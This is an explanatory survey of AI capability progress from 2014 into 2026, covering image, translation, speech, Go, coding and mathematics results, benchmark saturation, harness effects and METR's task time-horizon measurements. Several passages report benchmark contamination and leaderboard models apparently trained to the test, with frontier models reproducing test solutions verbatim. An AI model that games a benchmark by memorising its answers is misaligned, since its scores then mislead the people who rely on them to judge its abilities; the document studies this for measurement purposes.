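# AI capability progress from 2014 to 2025: what changed, how fast, and what it says about future progress

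## What AI systems could do in 2014 and in 2025

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by perceiving, reasoning or using language. Most leading AI systems since the early 2010s have been neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers from examples, so programmers don't have to write the rules for telling a cat from a dog. AI capability progress is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do.

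In 2014 a leading AI system did one job, such as naming the object in a photograph or translating English sentences into French. By the end of 2025 a single model could accept text, pictures and sound, and could write working software. The strongest systems could solve problems set for the world's best school mathematicians. Researchers usually track such changes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let them compare systems from different makers and years.

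### Eight tasks, then and now

The change from 2014 to 2025 is easy to see in image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The generator turned random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator estimated the probability that a given picture was real rather than generated. Training pushed the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator mistook for real ones. The output was tiny, with handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and grey faces at 48 by 48, based on the training image sizes given in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). Users could not request a particular face. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their samples were "at least competitive with the better generative models in the literature".

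Three years later, according to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), generated faces were already hard to tell from photographs, and by 2022 systems could draw from a written description, such as a Pomeranian in a crown on a king's throne with two tiger soldiers beside it. In November 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had tried it for a few days before its release, judged it the best image generator then available. It produces pictures at up to 4K resolution, or roughly eight million pixels, compared with 2,304 for a 2014 face. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* shows it merging as many as 14 input pictures into one scene and setting whole paragraphs of legible text inside an image. Google chose these examples itself, but the 2014 system could not produce even one readable sentence.

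How well people can spot AI-generated pictures depends on which ones they see. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 participants a mix of real portraits and ones made in July 2025 by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants averaged 85.2% correct. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people, who were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Pavão had run each prompt several times on the generator Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic result, reasoning that people who post such pictures also choose their best. That selection probably explains much of the gap, though the different generators may also contribute.

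In 2014, the standard test of image recognition was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest. Every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted the same unseen pictures into 1,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The categories included Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which most people could not tell apart. The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). For 6.7% of the pictures, GoogLeNet's five best guesses did not include the right label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports error rates of 5.1% for one well-practised human and 12.0% for a second, who labelled a smaller sample.

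A network beat the better of those two people in February 2015. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which announced the result, rightly warned that it did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since the human errors came largely from fine distinctions between similar categories and from not knowing that a category existed. By late 2025, choosing one label from a list had become a small part of what models did with a picture. In one demonstration, Google gave a model a photograph of three drinks cans and told it to translate all the English text on them into Korean and change nothing else. The model had to find the words on the curved metal, read them, translate them and redraw them.

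In 2014, most machine translation still relied on statistical systems that matched short phrases in one language to phrases in another. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes that approach as dominant for decades. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) came close to its performance with a purely neural system. Their system scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The year's best entry scored 37.0. The system's French vocabulary was limited to 80,000 words, so when a sentence mentioned Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member at the carmaker Audi, the translation kept "Ulrich" but replaced the surname with a placeholder for an unknown word.

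*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a large human evaluation in which professional annotators judged translations of whole documents, many selected for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The human reference translation reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. That result depends on how good the human translators were, so it does not show that machines translate better than the best professionals. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

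In December 2014, the Chinese company Baidu presented Deep Speech, a speech recognition network that got about one word in six wrong on recorded telephone conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model released in May 2024, takes speech as one of its inputs and answers aloud in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation, according to Stanford University's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Transcription remained imperfect. When Kocmi and colleagues used Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022, to transcribe YouTube clips, it sometimes invented text and almost never punctuated Japanese. Speech was also the hardest material in their test to translate, probably because of transcription errors.

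Computers had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but in March 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start to defeat the professional Norimoto Yoda. Two years later AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one with no head start. By 2025 Go programs far stronger than any professional ran on home computers, although the amateur Kellin Pelrine had beaten top programs in 2023 by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

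The high point for conversational AI in 2014 was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. At an event in London, it persuaded a third of the judges that it was human after five minutes of typed chat. Much of its success came from the persona, which excused poor English and patchy knowledge. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a harder version, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was which. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. Passing for a person is a limited test of conversation, but it was used in both years.

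Hardly any AI system from 2014 can be compared with later ones on programming. That year, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a network that read very short programs and predicted their output, but did not write programs itself. They considered it a success that the network could add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. A later benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether AI systems can fix real problems from public software projects. The AI Index reports that systems fixed 4.4% of these problems in 2023 and that the best systems could fix most of them by 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its models had solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest.

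Progress in mathematics was similarly large. Symbolic algebra software had existed for decades by 2014, but a person had to turn the problem into equations. A 2014 research system by Nate Kushman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington could read school algebra problems in plain English, and it solved roughly 70% of its test set. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Before then, systems that did well on contest problems were not always reliable on simpler ones. At the end of 2024 the AI Index still found that language models failed at arithmetic and planning problems larger than those in their training, including ones that ordinary logical methods solve with certainty.

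### How the systems changed

Most of the 2014 results came from training one network on labelled examples of one task. GoogLeNet, for example, could only sort images into the 1,000 categories it was trained on. A new task required new labelled examples and often a new network design.

The translation system of Sutskever and colleagues also had difficulty connecting words that it processed many steps apart. It read an English sentence one word at a time, compressed it into 8,000 numbers, and wrote the French from those numbers alone. Reversing the order of the English words raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU. The researchers had no complete explanation but thought reversal helped because it put the first English words next to the first French ones.

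The transformer, a network design that a team at Google published in 2017, made that trick unnecessary. It dropped word-by-word reading and, as *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes, relied on self-attention. For each word in a passage, the network computes how much weight to give every other word and updates its representation of the word accordingly. A noun can therefore directly affect how the network represents a pronoun forty words later. The design also suits modern chips because, during training, the network processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, as older networks did. This made much larger networks practical.

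Developers then began training large networks, nearly always transformers, to predict the next token in general text such as web pages, books and computer code. These networks are called large language models. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and can be a whole word or a piece of one. Three English words come to about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). This first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no labels because the text already contains the correct next token. It also covers many subjects at once. Google's 2022 model PaLM could translate, answer questions and explain jokes, including one written to confuse the listener.

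Pretraining worked better with larger models. Each network in the 2014 translator had 384 million parameters, while OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion. Scale is also measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A frontier model is among the most capable, or the most compute-intensive, when it is released.

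Researchers' explanations of progress also changed. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues credited most of the recent gains in vision to "new ideas, algorithms and improved network architectures", and pointed out that GoogLeNet used a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. By 2025 Our World in Data attributed much of the recent improvement to larger systems, more data and more computation. Both may be right about their own period. The difference matters for forecasting because companies can't schedule new ideas the way they can schedule chip purchases.

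A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI published a remedy in early 2022. First, people wrote good answers, and the model was trained on them. Next, people ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model's parameters so that its answers earned higher scores from the second network. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way.

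Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. These models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer, through reinforcement learning largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. Writing out the working takes more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a query. According to the AI Index, o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it cost nearly six times as much and ran 30 times slower.

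A month after o1-preview, the American company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many such steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A programming agent opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, work that people did themselves in 2014.

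### What changed, how fast, and whether it will continue

Comparing 2014 with 2025 shows what changed but not how fast, because different abilities improved at different times. Within two years, Go programs went from needing a four-stone handicap to beating Lee Sedol. Programming systems made most of their visible gains after 2020. To measure a rate, researchers need many dated results on a common scale. Whether that rate will last depends on what produced it and on whether the supply of money, chips, data and ideas continues.

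AI systems have already advanced beyond what they could do at the end of 2025. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026) used portraits from the same two generators as Kim and Kim. It found that the best models were more accurate than young adults, the age group that usually does well, but still worse at judging how far to trust their own answers. This is progress on one narrow visual task, so it is weak evidence of how much AI improved at programming or mathematics in the same months.

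## Scores on single benchmarks

The simplest way to measure the rate of progress is to track scores on a single benchmark, because the questions stay the same while the systems change. Most benchmarks also come with a human reference score, so it is possible to identify the month when a system first beat it. Saturation is different, and happens when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. As Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), models can pass the human score and still differ measurably.

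### Photographs and reading tests

The ImageNet challenge began in 2010 with a winning error rate of 28.2%. AlexNet, a neural network, won with 16.4% in 2012, and GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014. ResNet won with 3.57% in 2015. SENet reached 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. A network first beat the human error rate of 5.1% in February 2015. That human rate came from one person labelling 1,500 pictures, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* notes that the person had practised on sample pictures to learn which categories existed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* puts an "optimistic" human annotator at 2.4% on a smaller set of 204 pictures, a rate the winning networks did not match until 2017.

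*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a reading benchmark of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph, so a system only has to find it. The F1 score measures the overlap between the words a system picks and the words people picked. The best model at launch scored 51.0%. The human score, 86.8%, measures how well crowdworkers agreed with one another when they answered the questions again at a suggested pace of five in two minutes.

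Estimates of the human score on SQuAD differ. *NewsQA* (2016) quotes 90.5% from the SQuAD team and 80.7% from a second method, when the best published system already had 77.8%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses 91.2%, which a system passed in September 2018. By the 80.7% figure, systems would have counted as "superhuman" much sooner. In March 2019, a system beat the human score on SQuAD 2.0, a sequel that added unanswerable questions, only ten months after its release.

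GLUE, released in April 2018, averaged results over nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. That month, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human score of 87.1, from non-experts who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The paper called this score a conservative estimate and warned that little room for improvement remained. By July, a system had scored 88.4.

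Its replacement, SuperGLUE, started at 71.5 in May 2019 against a human score of 89.8. According to *SuperGLUE* (2019), most of that human score came from crowdworkers who trained on up to 30 examples per task, with five of them then voting on each answer. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score with 90.3 in January 2021. The half-point margin means little because six of the ten human scores rest on 100 test questions each, as *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out. If true accuracy is 90%, a score measured on 100 questions has a standard error of three points.

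### Exams, puzzles and research problems

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), uses multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects rather than language tasks. Random guessing would score 25%, and ordinary crowdworkers scored 34.5%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives GPT-3's score as 43.9%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate based on the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where that figure was available, such as 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and on "an educated guess" for the rest. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 92.3% in September 2024.

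MATH (2021) is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at launch solved 6.9%. The human scores used for comparison come from only two people. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. According to the AI Index, GPT-4o scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%, both in 2024.

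GPQA Diamond (2023) has 198 science questions that well-educated people outside the field mostly get wrong, even with access to the web. GPT-4 scored about 39% and specialists about 81%, though the specialists' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept questions on which specialists agreed. Experts OpenAI later recruited scored about 70%. The AI Index reports a gain of 48.9 percentage points by the end of 2024, which put the best system near 88%.

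François Chollet, then at Google, designed ARC-AGI-1 (2019) to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20%. Paid online workers average about 77%, and science and engineering graduates about 98%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, up from a previous record of 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) uses harder puzzles, each solved by at least two people. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and it compares how many actions a system and a person need. The best score at its release was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

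Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) test the limits of expert knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so first scores were bound to be low. The AI Index reports 8.8% for the top system. On Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the news site QbitAI. Neither benchmark has a human reference score that a single person could be expected to match.

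The most recent scores in the table below come mainly from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The figures are OpenAI's own, including those for competitors' models. For older tests, the last column gives the best score from the period when developers still competed on them.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Human reference | First system above it | Later score |
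|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (error) | 2010 | 28.2% | 5.1% | February 2015 | 2.25% (2017) |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0% | 91.2% | September 2018 | 95.4% (2020) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | by July 2019 | 88.4 (2019) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 90.3 (2021) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% (2020) | about 77% (online workers) | by December 2024 | 98.5% (September 2026) |
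| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate) | December 2023 | 92.3% (September 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90% (one medallist) | by September 2024 | 97.9% (early 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | about 81% | December 2024 | 96.0% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | none | – | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.8% | none | – | 65.0% with tools (September 2026) |
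| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | every puzzle solved by at least two people | – | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | none | – | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 100% | – | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

### Whether benchmarks wear out faster

AI systems took nearly five years to pass the human score on ImageNet, 27 months on SQuAD, 15 on GLUE, 20 on SuperGLUE, 39 on MMLU, 42 on MATH and 13 on GPQA Diamond. The best score rose from 5% or less to at least 95% in 18 months on ARC-AGI-2 and in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4. The times for these last three tests are much shorter than those for MMLU and MATH, which date from 2020 and 2021, but about the same as for GLUE.

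The time between a benchmark's release and AI passing the human score has shortened recently, partly because of when the benchmarks were published. ARC-AGI-1, MATH and GPQA Diamond came out in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and AI systems had passed the human score on all three by the end of 2024, with the largest jumps coming from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The waits of 61, 42 and 13 months mostly reflect how long each test had been out when those models arrived. A similar test published in mid-2024 would have had a wait of six months, even if AI had improved no faster.

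The comparison also has a selection problem, because it includes only tests for which the wait is over. It leaves out Humanity's Last Exam, for example, which is 20 months old and has a best score of 65.0% in OpenAI's table.

Akhtar and colleagues avoid human scores altogether. They take the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark, s₁ and s₅, and compare the gap with the error to expect from a test of n questions:

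SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. They use √n instead of n to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. On the September 2026 scores for GPQA Diamond, where the best model has 96.0% and the fifth 93.7%, the index is 0.93. With plain n it would be 0.34. The choice can therefore change whether a single benchmark counts as highly saturated, although they found that the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little.

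The index does not show how close the leading model is to a perfect score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the top five scores range from 97.6% down to 73.2%, which gives a low index of about 0.17. The test still separates the models below the top, but Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated because the leading model has almost no questions left to solve.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. If all benchmarks saturated at the same slow pace, the share among the newer ones should be much lower. The result is consistent with recent benchmarks saturating quickly, but the study captures only one point in time, and its sample favours benchmarks that developers had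 already adopted. Saturation did not differ measurably between benchmarks with private and public questions, though only four of the 60 kept their questions private.

### What a score can hide

Errors in a benchmark's answer key or grading program set a ceiling below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to public software projects, which engineers screened in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. A system passes a task when its code satisfies hidden tests taken from the original repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

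The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asked for a change to how a program draws diagrams, but its tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the request never gave. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't in the request. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The test itself may therefore explain much of the apparent slowdown.

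Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a software release that had introduced the option the tests required. This is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data. To check how extensive it was, OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions word for word, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

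OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks count, because its models compete on them. But anyone can check OpenAI's examples against the public code, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

In February 2026, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but it withdrew that advice later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An 80.3% pass rate is 587 tasks, but the panel left only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks the engineers considered broken. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores,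 so the size of the rise is hard to interpret until someone separates these effects.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 therefore come from slightly different tests, but no plausible number of flawed problems could explain such a large gap.

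A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, returns results and manages what the model can remember. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. OpenAI published the 99.9% score and said in a footnote that its setup changed two settings to match real use better and did not target the benchmark.

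The higher figure, 99.9%, is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools would get, but the standard figure is the right one for comparing models. OpenAI's table compared 99.9% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which had no such help. When neither model had that help, Astra's lead was 32 points instead of 70. Even the lower figure is a very large rise from 0.50% six months earlier.

Smaller effects of this kind also appear in the older results. Google obtained Gemini Ultra's MMLU score with a prompting method that other developers had not used. According to the AI Index, developers' MMLU scores can differ by up to five points from those that academic researchers later measure. The 2026 scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from models that could use tools, so the tools may account for part of the rise from 8.8%.

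### Tests with fresh questions

The most direct check on a suspicious score is to write new questions of the same kind and test the models again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They gathered 10,000 new pictures from the same website and period as the originals, and crowdworkers checked the labels under the original instructions. With one guess per picture, every model did worse by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. With five guesses, the best fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress on the ImageNet contest.

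The order of the models hardly changed. The new accuracy followed the old one almost exactly along a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. Researchers had tuned their networks against the old test pictures for years, but if later gains had come from fitting those particular pictures, they should have shrunk or vanished on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover nearly the original accuracies by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

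Later work supports that reading and explains most of the drop. The team had matched the difficulty of old and new pictures by the share of crowdworkers who accepted each label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined this method in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With few workers per picture, the share is noisy, and some hard pictures looked easy by luck. After they took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, discuss a possible cause for the rest, which is that pictures with several objects, and so several right answers, may be distributed differently in the two sets.

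Language models have a worse problem, because they train on much of the public web, which can include the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic questions, in number of steps and size of answers. They didn't use a language model to write them. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so greater difficulty can't explain a model's lower score on the new ones.

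The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the frontier models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Such uneven losses can change the order of models with similar scores, so the ranking was less secure than ImageNet's. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard lost a great deal, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence of training aimed at the test. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K questions also tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation.

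Memorisation explains only part of these scores. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on problems it could not have seen, but still solved over half of them. The frontier models' scores may have stayed stable because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic for leaked answers not to matter. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

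A 2026 result in cybersecurity points to much larger gaps. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had read about the older flaws, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra still led on that version, with 39.0% to Sol's 5.5%. The drop is hard to interpret because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and nobody matched the difficulty of the two versions the way Zhang and colleagues did.

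### From order and dates to a rate

Given these checks, single benchmarks can usually show which of two systems is better at a task when the gap is wide, and they can date a change to within a few months. For example, systems could not do FrontierMath's hardest problems in mid-2025 but could do most of them by September 2026, a change large enough to see even with an imperfect answer key.

No test in the table stayed informative for ten years, so none gives a rate of progress for the whole decade. ImageNet has the longest useful series, with the error halving about every 23 months for seven years, but it stops in 2017, before the first large language models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that even a good trend on one test is little help in predicting results on others: speech recognition scores in 2013 might have allowed a forecast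 of speech recognition in 2015, but not of the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016. It adds that language models beat people at a reading test in 2018 while remaining useless for most work.

Tests from the same period also show different rates of progress. The error rate on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from about 95% at launch to 2.4% in September 2026, halving every two to three months. The error rate on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 91% to 35% over a slightly longer period, taking more than a year to halve. Both tests measured frontier models, and most of the difference comes from which questions the test makers chose. Tracking progress over a longer period requires a common scale for easy and hard tests, such as the time a skilled person takes to complete each task.

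## The length of task a system can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, places easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At the 50% rate, METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish in far less time, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

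### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. Sixty-six are single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four file names belongs to a shell script. The team wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 are software tasks from HCAST, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver writes a program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each.

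The team then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The team had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

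Each model worked through software that gave it tools and tried each task about eight times. A program scored every attempt, and the team turned the scores into passes and failures. On RE-Bench, an attempt passed if it matched the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

For each model, the team fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

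Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The fit picks the values of h and β that best match the recorded passes and failures, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Setting the probability to 80% instead gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

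The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6, which is roughly the value for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together but changes the slope much less.

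A system's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon, even though it averages about half. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find out what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its attempts, compared with 2 for o1. o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

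### The series since 2019

METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January and measured 14 models again. The table uses results from that version for most models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The rounded values for GPT-3.5 and o1, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
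|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
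| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours or more | beyond the test's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The last row comes from a newer test. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new test has longer tasks, so its values don't line up exactly with the older ones, but they roughly agree. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours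 in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months per doubling.

The series covers only about half of the period from 2014 to 2025. The systems of 2014 sorted pictures or translated sentences, and they could not have attempted even the three-second question about file names. The series also includes only three models from before 2023, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR has not measured them on the enlarged test.

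### How the start date changes the rate

Growth looks faster when the series starts later. The doubling times below come from Kwa and colleagues and from METR's January comparison of the old and enlarged tests. The last column gives the growth factor per year, calculated as 2^(365/doubling time in days).

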